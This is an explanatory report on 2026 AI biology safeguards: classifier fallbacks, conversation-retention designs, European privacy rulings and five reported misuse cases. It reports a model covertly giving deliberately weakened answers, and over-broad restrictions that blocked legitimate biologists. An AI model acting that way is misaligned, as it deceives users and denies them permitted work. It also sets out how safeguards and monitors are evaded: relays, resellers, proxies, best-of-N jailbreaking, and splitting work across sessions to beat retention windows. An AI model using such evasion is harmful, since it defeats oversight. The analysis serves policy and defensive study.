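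The 85 percent figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes, so it does not measure how many of the remaining ones are justified. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one. It reports only having verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content. If protection stayed about the same, the original restriction was far broader than necessary by August, though perhaps not in June, when the narrower classifier did not yet exist. The necessity condition therefore has to apply continuously. An operator that starts with a broad restriction because it has nothing better should keep looking for a narrower one and publish a date for reviewing its progress.

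How much a biologist loses when Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 5.5 depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports benchmark results that allow a rough comparison, because Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organizations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 percent. If the gap were this small on other biology tasks, the fallback would barely hinder either researchers or attackers. The gap was much larger on a broader test of scientific research, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7 percent. Researchers running long, multi-step projects may therefore lose the most.

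Anthropic apologized for a Fable 5 restriction unrelated to biology. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* explains that the restriction was meant to prevent people from using Fable 5 to train other AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the model gave such users deliberately weakened answers without telling them, and Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The company promised to change the restriction after an outcry. The biology restrictions affected many more people but always displayed a notice.

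Users were right to object more strongly to the hidden restriction. A biologist who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may waste months on a bad experiment, whereas one who sees a notice can consult a colleague or another tool. A company can have good reasons to keep its classifier's exact triggers secret, but they do not justify presenting a deliberately poor answer as the model's best.

### Whether monitoring deters lawful questions

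Monitoring can also affect people who never trigger a classifier, if they stop asking questions because someone might be watching. The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, which revealed mass surveillance of internet use. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles were lawful to read and covered terrorism-related subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views fell by about 20 percent after the revelations, and their earlier upward trend reversed.

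The study is open to several objections. Its data left out Wikipedia's mobile site when many readers were moving from computers to phones, so part of the fall may reflect that move. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, which would make the later fall look larger. Penney found no similar drop in articles on less sensitive subjects, which partly answers the first objection but does less to answer the second, because interest in terrorism follows different news. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period and found a smaller fall, of a few percent, in American searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Some deterrence therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

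These results conflict less than they seem to with the small effects in the HIV studies. Most people in those studies did not know the policy, whereas a Pew survey found that 87 percent of Americans had heard of the government surveillance programs. Deterrence probably depends on how many people know about the monitoring and what they think will happen to them.

AI companies' duty to explain their monitoring could itself discourage lawful questions. A student who sees a fallback notice right after asking a question may also wonder whether she is under suspicion. A company can reduce this worry by making sure that a fallback alone does not lead a person to read the conversation, and by saying so in the notice. It can also check whether biology questions fall after a new policy becomes public while chemistry or history questions do not. Such a drop would be evidence of deterrence that the company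 could publish without revealing anyone's conversations.

### Checking identity instead of reading messages

A company could tell the vaccine researcher from an attacker by finding out who she is. Trusted access programs check users' identities and give approved users capabilities that the company withholds from the public. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause some researchers "high friction". OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering, among other things, their biosafety and security controls.

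OpenAI applies a similar approach to GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery. According to The Decoder, when the model launched in April 2026, organizations had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit use to approved people in secure environments. At first only American business customers could apply, but eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In August, Anthropic still limited most biologists to Opus models while it set up an access program with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives vetted researchers Mythos models with looser biology restrictions.

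Whether an identity check intrudes more than reading messages depends on whom it covers and what it replaces. Verification requires a researcher to give up her anonymity and reveal her employer and perhaps details of her laboratory. But she hands over these few facts knowingly, and only people who want the restricted capabilities have to provide them. Content monitoring covers every user and any private matters they mention. If a service has 10 million users and 20,000 of them need advanced virology, checking those 20,000 is much less intrusive than monitoring all 10 million and having people read the flagged conversations. Requiring identification from every user would reverse the comparison, because millions of people with no interest in virology would lose their anonymity and gain nothing.

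In practice, verification adds to monitoring more often than it replaces it. Anthropic by default stores Mythos conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring, so a vetted scientist gives up her anonymity and still has her questions stored. Companies have a reason to do both, because scientific training does not rule out misuse, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* shows, and someone could steal a vetted researcher's account. But verification should at least change how a company responds to a flag. A virology question from a virologist is weak evidence of misuse, so the company should require further evidence, such as a stated harmful purpose or work far outside her declared project, before a person reads her messages.

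Identity checks also exclude some honest people, including staff at the start-ups and small foreign institutions that suppliers already find hard to vet. An independent researcher may not qualify for a program meant for institutions. If companies use trusted access to justify broad restrictions on everyone else, they should publish how many applicants they reject and how long decisions take, and let rejected applicants appeal.

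### Attackers who use open-weight models

None of these layers is dependable against someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Even the model's trained refusals may fail, because the user controls the model. If careful attackers all choose this option, companies' monitoring will miss the people they most need to find.

Open-weight models appear to be less capable than the best closed models, but an attacker may not need the best model available. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute cited estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. That August, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI had trained a version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, and it still performed worse than the company's closed model o3. However, o3 had already outscored most expert virologists at laboratory troubleshooting.

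Open-weight models also eventually catch up to any particular level of capability. If the gap is still four to eight months, an open-weight model could match what Fable 5 offered in June 2026 between October 2026 and February 2027. Monitoring therefore delays attackers' access to a capability, which can still be valuable. Suppose a new capability would raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 1 in 10,000, and that such a pandemic would kill 10 million people. A six-month delay would save an average of 500 lives. It would save more if governments used the time to improve DNA screening, early detection or vaccine production, because those measures would still work once the capability was widely available.

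The other reply is that many attackers are careless. People tend to use the tools they already have, and they may not expect a company to notice a few questions about biology. The scientists whom Anthropic says it blocked were using Claude even though open-weight models existed. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a hosting company, which could run the same automatic checks as OpenAI or Anthropic. These points make a good case for inexpensive classifiers, which can stop careless attempts without a person reading anyone's conversation, but a weaker case for extensive human review or long storage, since the most careful attackers would avoid those too.

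Developers of open-weight models can also reduce the danger without monitoring users. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data greatly reduced its knowledge of the subject, and that the effect persisted through extensive further training meant to restore that knowledge. The models were small, and filtering does not help against someone who already has the information. But where filtering works, it deserves priority over any measure that requires reading conversations, because it does not intrude on users' privacy.

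Anthropic justified Fable 5's classifiers by the risk that the model would give malicious users help they could not get elsewhere. By that reasoning, once an open-weight model offers the same help, Anthropic should stop restricting it for ordinary users, unless the company can show that the restriction still stops enough careless attackers. At that point, the restriction denies careful attackers very little but hinders vaccine researchers as much as before.

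## The 2026 dispute over storing AI conversations

Most of the checks described so far examine one exchange at a time and need to keep very little afterward. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that such checks were not enough for their most capable models, because some misuse becomes visible only when software compares many conversations. That comparison requires someone to store the conversations for a while, and the companies spent much of the year working out with their business customers who should store them.

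Until then, some businesses had avoided storage through zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which an AI provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing. Anthropic offered ZDR to approved users of its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. Under these agreements, Anthropic still stored the results of its safety classifiers and could keep content to combat misuse or comply with the law.

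### From the June rule to the November beta

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps every prompt and reply for 30 days, including those from customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. Flagged content can stay for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from early September.

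Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. A bank or law firm that lets another company hold its clients' data may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that businesses used to zero data retention would dislike the rule and that it could lose customers if rivals did not adopt a similar one.

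OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's logging requirement and confirmed on August 19 that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), software that looks for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic would let businesses hold the logs themselves.

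Anthropic confirmed this on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) keeps the conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's software checks them there. More than 100 customers helped design it, and Anthropic consulted every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses. But Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, had already pointed out that moving a compulsory copy does not abolish it.

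EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models for their own internal use. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the public beta opened on November 23. Some customers could therefore use the models for nearly twelve weeks without the stored history that Anthropic had called necessary in June. Anthropic may have thought these customers unlikely to cause harm, or it may have feared losing them. Either way, it was not prepared to insist on a rule that covered every customer.

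By December both systems were available to some customers. EFS worked with Claude directly and through Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft's Foundry service. In late November OpenAI listed PSP in its developer documentation as an option for ZDR customers, with a setup guide. The documentation cites an appendix to the PSP technical white paper, so OpenAI had released the paper by then, after promising it for September.

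### Why a provider might need old conversations

Anthropic's clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A check that examines each message in isolation cannot distinguish a persistent attacker from someone who phrased one question badly. Stolen passwords are another example, because software can recognize a thief's unusual behavior only if it has a record of how the real user behaves.

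*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a cyberattack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* presents cyberattacks as the main reason for both new systems. Anthropic says that EFS also looks for attempts to develop biological weapons, and the same reasoning applies to biology, since an attacker can split a project into harmless-looking questions. But in announcing their systems, neither company said how many biological attempts stored history had exposed that message-by-message checks had missed. That figure would be the best evidence that storage is necessary.

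A provider could also track behavior over time without storing the text of conversations. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, points out that no system can detect such behavior without keeping some record. Anthropic already kept classifier results for ZDR customers, and a provider could keep a short score for each exchange and add the scores up. Scores would work well against best-of-N attacks, because each failed attempt would leave one. They would work less well against a project whose pieces all look innocent, because a score reflects only what the classifier was looking for at the time, and nobody could later check the text for anything else. A provider that wants to store full conversations should show how many more real attempts it finds that way.

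### Four ways to arrange the storage

The table compares the main designs. The EFS row assumes that the customer has switched on all three options (the customer's own storage, the customer's own encryption keys and fully automated review), because Anthropic lets customers choose each separately.

| Design | Who holds the data and keys | Who sees an alert | What a person may read | When the data are deleted |
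|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ZDR with message-by-message checks | Nobody keeps the text, though the provider may keep classifier results | The provider, about a single exchange | Nothing, with narrow legal exceptions | After processing |
| Provider-held logs (Anthropic's June rule) | The provider or its cloud partner; eligible customers can add their own keys | The provider's safety staff | Approved reviewers may read flagged conversations | After 30 days, or up to two years if flagged |
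| Customer-held logs with automated checks (EFS) | The customer | The customer's security team | The customer's staff may read flagged conversations; Anthropic's may not | Accounts differ: after 30 days, or under the customer's own policy |
| Private processing with a narrow signal (PSP) | The customer, or OpenAI with keys that only the customer has | The customer in full; OpenAI sees a category and a severity | The customer's staff may read everything; OpenAI's may read only what the customer shares | No announced period for the customer's copy; normally up to 30 days in OpenAI's encrypted logs |

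The legal exceptions include images that may show child sexual abuse. American law requires OpenAI to report them, so OpenAI keeps them for manual review even under ZDR. The uncertainty about deletion under EFS matters more for most users. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* expected the 30-day requirement to remain. Anthropic refers only to a "rolling window" of traffic. If customers can choose how long to keep the data, some companies could delete conversations after a week, leaving the software little to compare, and others could keep their employees' conversations for years.

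Customer-held logs and private processing are very similar and differ mainly in what the provider learns. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted its retention rule to give it enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case content and the provider to keep the alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way toward OpenAI's position.

### One project in twenty sessions

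Suppose an employee of a biotechnology company uses the firm's account to plan a weapon. He works in twenty sessions, one each weekday for four weeks, and in each he asks for help with a single task that a legitimate researcher might also need help with. An attacker is twice as likely as an innocent user to have any one of these sessions. If the odds that a given user is an attacker start at 1 to a million, one session raises them only to 2 to a million. If all twenty sessions were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, making them roughly even.

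Under full ZDR, the classifier evaluates each session separately. No single session looks dangerous enough to block, so nobody learns of the project. The design also leaves an innocent colleague undisturbed.

With provider-held logs, all twenty sessions fall within the 30 days. Software compares them and flags the account, and an approved reviewer reads the conversations. If the reviewer recognizes the pattern, the provider can suspend the account. But the twenty sessions are not really independent evidence, because a vaccine researcher at the firm who works on the same virus might ask all twenty questions for one innocent reason. The reviewer, who has only the text, may not be able to tell her from the attacker. In her case, a stranger has read the firm's unpublished research, and the provider may keep it for up to two years.

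Under EFS, the software creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which Pogorelec says contains neither prompts nor replies. The firm's security team retrieves it, finds the flagged conversations in the firm's own storage, and reports back to Anthropic. Unlike any AI provider, the team can look up which project each employee works on, so it can quickly clear the vaccine researcher and ask the other man why he has spent a month on a virus nobody assigned him. Because this evidence comes from outside the conversation, it is the kind of independent second check that reduces false positives most.

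Under PSP, the firm receives the full alert and can investigate in the same way. OpenAI learns only something like "biology, high severity" and uses it to decide whether to act against the account. If the firm thinks the alert is wrong, it can send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

A patient attacker can weaken all the designs that rely on storage. If he spreads the same sessions evenly over sixty days, a 30-day window contains only ten of them, which multiply the odds by about a thousand instead of a million. Dividing the work between two unrelated accounts gives him a similar advantage. A provider that holds the logs can, at least in principle, compare different customers' accounts. EFS makes this harder because the data sit in separate stores. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic.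 Keeping everything for longer would solve part of the problem but reduce every innocent user's privacy. Keeping only the scores for longer would be less intrusive.

EFS also changes who can read an employee's conversations. If the vaccine researcher has asked Claude about a pregnancy or a difficult manager, she might well prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read it rather than somebody in her own company. Many employers could log such conversations anyway, but EFS gives them a reason to do so and a team whose job is to review them. A company that adopts EFS should limit that team to the conversations in a Safety Case and tell its staff about the limit.

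### When the customer is the attacker

Customer-held review suits the threats that banks worry about, such as an employee misusing the bank's account or a thief stealing a password. In those cases, the bank and Anthropic both want to catch the misuse. But if the owner of a biotechnology company is running a weapon project himself, the Safety Case goes to him. He can ignore it, delete the conversations, and learn from the alert which sessions looked suspicious.

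Biological attackers have operated this way before. Aum Shinrikyo bought supplies through companies it controlled. A dishonest intermediary is a related danger because it may pass on requests from many users whom the AI provider never sees. One of the biology cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved a relay with zero data retention (ZDR).

Provider-held logs are the strongest design against such a customer, which is the best argument for the June rule. PSP is second because it sends OpenAI a signal that the customer cannot suppress. But that signal is a label, which is poor evidence for a serious decision. A real vaccine company and a front for a weapon project might both produce "biology, high severity" every week. If OpenAI acts on the label alone, it will harm vaccine companies. If it asks for an explanation first, the honest company has to give up some of its privacy to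 clear itself, while the dishonest one can submit an edited transcript.

OpenAI can partly address this problem through what it calls Safety Retention, which lets it withdraw ZDR from a particular customer when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep that customer's flagged conversations and have people read them. This is much less intrusive than storing everyone's conversations, because it requires a reason to suspect somebody. However, OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a guilty customer can stop or move to an open-weight model. OpenAI also still cannot read the sessions that caused the alarm unless the customer shares them. Advance notice makes sense for an honest business with legal duties to its clients, but for a suspected biological weapon, OpenAI would do better to reserve the right to delay notice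 briefly, subject to approval by somebody outside the company.

Anthropic can also withdraw the temporary ZDR it gave some customers, including in response to misuse, and its *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers continue to check these customers' traffic. The company did not say in its September announcement whether its enforcement staff would learn of a Safety Case that a customer ignored. If the case concerns biology, they should at least receive its category and severity, because otherwise the design relies on every customer to report itself.

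A provider could also make transcripts harder to falsify without having to read them itself. After each exchange, it could compute a hash of the text, an irreversible calculation like the one in DP-3T, and keep only the result. It would include random data in the calculation and store that data with the conversation, so that nobody could identify a short message by guessing. If a customer later submitted a transcript, the provider could recompute the hashes to check whether any messages had been changed or left out. A customer could still destroy the conversations or the key that unlocks them, but failing to produce them would then be a reason to suspend that customer.

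The effectiveness of customer-held review therefore depends largely on which customers a provider accepts. For a large hospital with a security department and outside regulators, it is probably as protective as provider-held logs and plainly less intrusive, so it better meets the necessity condition. It offers almost no protection in a six-person start-up where the founder is also the security team. Eligibility for EFS should depend on whether someone independent of the people using the model will review the alerts, and small firms doing advanced biology could appoint an outside reviewer.

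### Software that can read what employees cannot

Both companies emphasize that their employees cannot read the conversations under these systems, but their software still has to read them. As explained in the article comparing the two companies' policies, software can scan encrypted text only after it is decrypted, so a promise about employees is weaker than a promise that the provider has no access. When that article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

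Some existing techniques could make the weaker promise easier to check. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor, whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Applied to stored conversations, the two could work like this:

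1. The customer encrypts the conversations and keeps the key.
2. The safety program starts in the sealed part of the processor, which signs a hash of the program's code.
3. The customer's computer compares that hash with the one for a version that auditors have approved. It releases the key only if they match.
4. The program decrypts the conversations inside the sealed area, checks them, and sends out only a category and a severity.

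OpenAI did not specify in its August preview whether PSP works this way. Even if it does, customers have to trust the maker of the processor and the auditors who approved the code. Every update changes the hash, so someone has to approve the code again, and quickly if the update fixes a security flaw. Tetali lists updates and appeals among the unsolved problems.

A narrow signal limits what can leak. With ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert can take only 40 values, or about five bits of information. But it does not prevent mission creep. If later management added a category for employees who discuss forming a union or leaking to a journalist, an alert would still carry only a few bits, and nobody at OpenAI would have read the conversations. The list of categories therefore needs as much protection as the text. A provider should publish the list, and customers' computers should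 withhold the key from any version of the program that extends the list without notice.

A court may also demand any stored conversations. During the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said this did not affect its ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. In September, it was still unclear whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI provider. The decentralized contact-tracing apps avoided this problem by never creating a central record, but EFS and PSP both depend on a stored copy that can be read.

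### Consumers had no such choice

Anthropic's June rule left its consumer plans unchanged because the company already stored those conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that PSP excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, which have never had ZDR. Consumers therefore have weaker privacy protection than business customers such as banks, even when they ask about something as sensitive as a medical symptom.

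The difference is partly justified. A lone attacker is more likely to have a personal account than a contract with a security review, and customer-held alerts would be useless for individuals because they would be reviewing themselves. But bargaining power also explains much of it. Banks could refuse to buy Fable 5 until Anthropic changed the terms, and they helped write the new ones, which no individual subscriber could do.

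Private processing avoids this limitation because it needs no security team on the customer's side. A provider could encrypt each consumer's history, let sealed software check it, and let a reviewer open only the conversations behind a serious biology alert, after a second automated check. The provider would have to solve practical problems such as lost keys, and it could not give a suspected attacker sole control over the evidence. But the consumer would keep her privacy unless something she wrote triggered an alert, which is overwhelmingly unlikely. Companies have already built most of this technology for businesses, so they should have to explain why they do not offer it to everyone.

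### The European rulings on keeping everyone's data

European courts have spent more than a decade on a similar question. A 2006 European Union directive required governments to make telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but it objected that the directive covered nearly the whole population, including people with no conceivable link to crime, and did not adequately limit who could use the data.

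In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court applied similar reasoning to national laws. Governments could order companies to keep data about particular groups or places connected with serious crime, but not about everyone. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court made an exception for states facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. They may order general retention for a limited time if a court or independent body can review the order. A short storage period does not by itself make a law acceptable. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks, slightly less than Anthropic's 30 days, and other traffic data for ten weeks.

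These rulings do not directly forbid Anthropic's rule. They concern laws that force companies to keep data, and they rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is addressed to EU institutions and member states. A company that chooses to keep its own logs is mainly subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets it process personal data when this is necessary for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. That test is looser, and customers can switch to a different model more easily than they can do without a telephone.

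The GDPR still limits private storage. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that private agencies could not keep records of people's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register did. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), it held that a social network could not use personal data for targeted advertising without limiting how long it used the data and which types it used. Preventing a biological attack is a far more important purpose than credit reporting or advertising, so a 30-day safety log would have a better chance of being upheld. But a company would have to justify each part of the log separately, and EFS and PSP make it harder to argue that the provider itself must hold every customer's text.

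AI logs are more intrusive than the data in these cases in one respect, because they consist mostly of the content of conversations. The 2006 directive did not cover the content of communications, and the court gave this as a reason why the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, ruled on stored content in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia required messaging services to keep all users' messages for six months and to help the security services decrypt them. The court found a violation of the right to private life, partly because the security services had direct access without adequate safeguards. The same court's *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) is relevant to EFS. It held that national courts had failed to protect a private company's employee whose employer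 had read his messages, partly because they had not determined whether the employer had warned him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

*La Quadrature du Net* also contains a rule that suits misuse detection well. When a state uses automated analysis of communications data to find terrorists, a person must individually re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against someone. The rule does not bind private AI companies, but they have the same reason to follow it, since most of their flags will be wrong. OpenAI would depart from the rule if it suspended a customer based on a category and severity that no person had checked against the conversations.

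The rulings would matter much more if a European government ordered AI companies to store all conversations to catch bioterrorists. The government could not rely on the general possibility that somebody might build a weapon, because the court requires a threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Intelligence about a particular group trying to make one might justify storing everyone's conversations for a few months. A permanent requirement would probably fail unless it covered only users or accounts that the government had a specific reason to suspect.

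## The five biology cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published five cases that show what made it suspect particular biologists. The cases are part of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, most of it unrelated to biology. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence about biological weapons before. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they give little idea of how common such work is.

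The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. Anthropic says they all got around the controls that keep people in certain countries from using Claude. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, lists China, Iran and Russia among those countries. The scientists used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, so the cases do not test the stricter classifiers that blocked many biologists over the summer.

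### Chikungunya and bird flu

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research when it gives an organism a new or stronger property. This research can help them develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

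The classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to AI models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content. Its developers had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse.

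Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its users kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners. Claude wrote much of the code for diverting sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals, a programming task that a biology classifier is unlikely to flag.

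The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results. Although the classifier worked as designed, Anthropic could not stop the project or fully prevent Claude from assisting it.

The second case also dates from May. A researcher outside the United States was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. Such viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher's plan included engineering the virus to carry changes associated with adaptation to mammals and with airborne spread. The plan was at an early stage, but the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

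The researcher belonged to a credible institution but hid by using an American server and an anonymous email address, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All the conversations took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical, but it also reports that Claude helped design the study, interpret data and decide which experiments mattered most, which few scientists would call clerical. The help may have been poor, since neither model can do expert-level biology. The safeguards limited the quality of the help but did not stop it, and it continued for several weeks before Anthropic banned the researcher.

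### Orthopoxviruses, venoms and toxins

The third case is another grant application, for work at a state-associated laboratory with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The applicant proposed to find viral genes that switch off one of the body's defenses, and to confirm that deleting such a gene makes the virus milder in mice. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the gene's function.

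Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The account looked far more suspicious than the science. Someone had created it from a random email address shortly before using it, and its operators logged in through proxies shared with a network of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to belong to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

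Resellers make monitoring more intrusive. A reviewer who opens a reseller's account to examine one grant application may have to search through the conversations of a dozen unrelated people. Banning the account also cuts off all of those people.

The last two cases involve venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides (small protein fragments) from several kinds of animals, and then to build a program to optimize them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. This is entirely plausible, and the physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, came from research on Gila monster venom. But the atlas also covered peptides that can paralyze, and the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates export restrictions,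 has agreed controls on some of the underlying toxins. The work belonged to a state-supported program, and international assessments had already raised concerns about this class of toxins in the same place.

In the fifth case, a researcher used Claude to redesign a range of toxins for a national research program, again mostly for therapeutic purposes. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a dangerous hemorrhagic-fever virus. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of these two vague.

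Claude did real research in both cases, and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from recreating known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the users in both cases were experts working on new molecules. A classifier broad enough to stop them would also stop much drug research, as biologists discovered when Fable 5 came out.

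Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its Supported Regions Policy, so it did not have to establish biological misuse. A laboratory in Boston could have done the same work without breaking that policy, and Claude would presumably have kept helping. Regional rules are useful because a company can enforce them without guessing at anyone's intentions. But a ban under such a rule is not a finding of misuse, so these two cases should not be counted as detections of people making weapons.

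### What affiliation and concealment can prove

Nobody in the five cases said they wanted to kill people. Anthropic argues that this is to be expected, since only unsophisticated attackers state their purpose. It compares the cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them what the program was for. The comparison is fair, but it makes suspicion very hard to refute. If a harmful statement counts as evidence of guilt and an innocent conversation is what a skilled attacker would produce, a scientist can't clear herself through anything she types.

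Anthropic therefore relied heavily on who the scientists worked for and how they had reached Claude. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told *New York Times* reporter Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. "But a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning."

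Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, is more cautious. He told Gounder that nobody can determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons program. The pathogens already make people ill in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but thinks it could equally reflect scientists trying to get the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help their American and European colleagues already had.

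Each of the main signals has an innocent explanation:

| Signal | Case | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work planned at a military institute | Chikungunya | The military wants a weapon | The military wants to protect its own troops from disease |
| Hidden location | All five | The work is secret | Claude is unavailable where the scientist works |
| Changes to a virus described as losses of function | Chikungunya | The researchers are disguising a more dangerous virus | The description is accurate |
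| Citing papers about dual-use risks | Venom peptides | The researchers know their work could cause harm | Conscientious scientists discuss such risks |
| Vague descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein | Redesigned toxins | The researcher is hiding a weapon project | The program has secrecy rules, or a rival might publish first |

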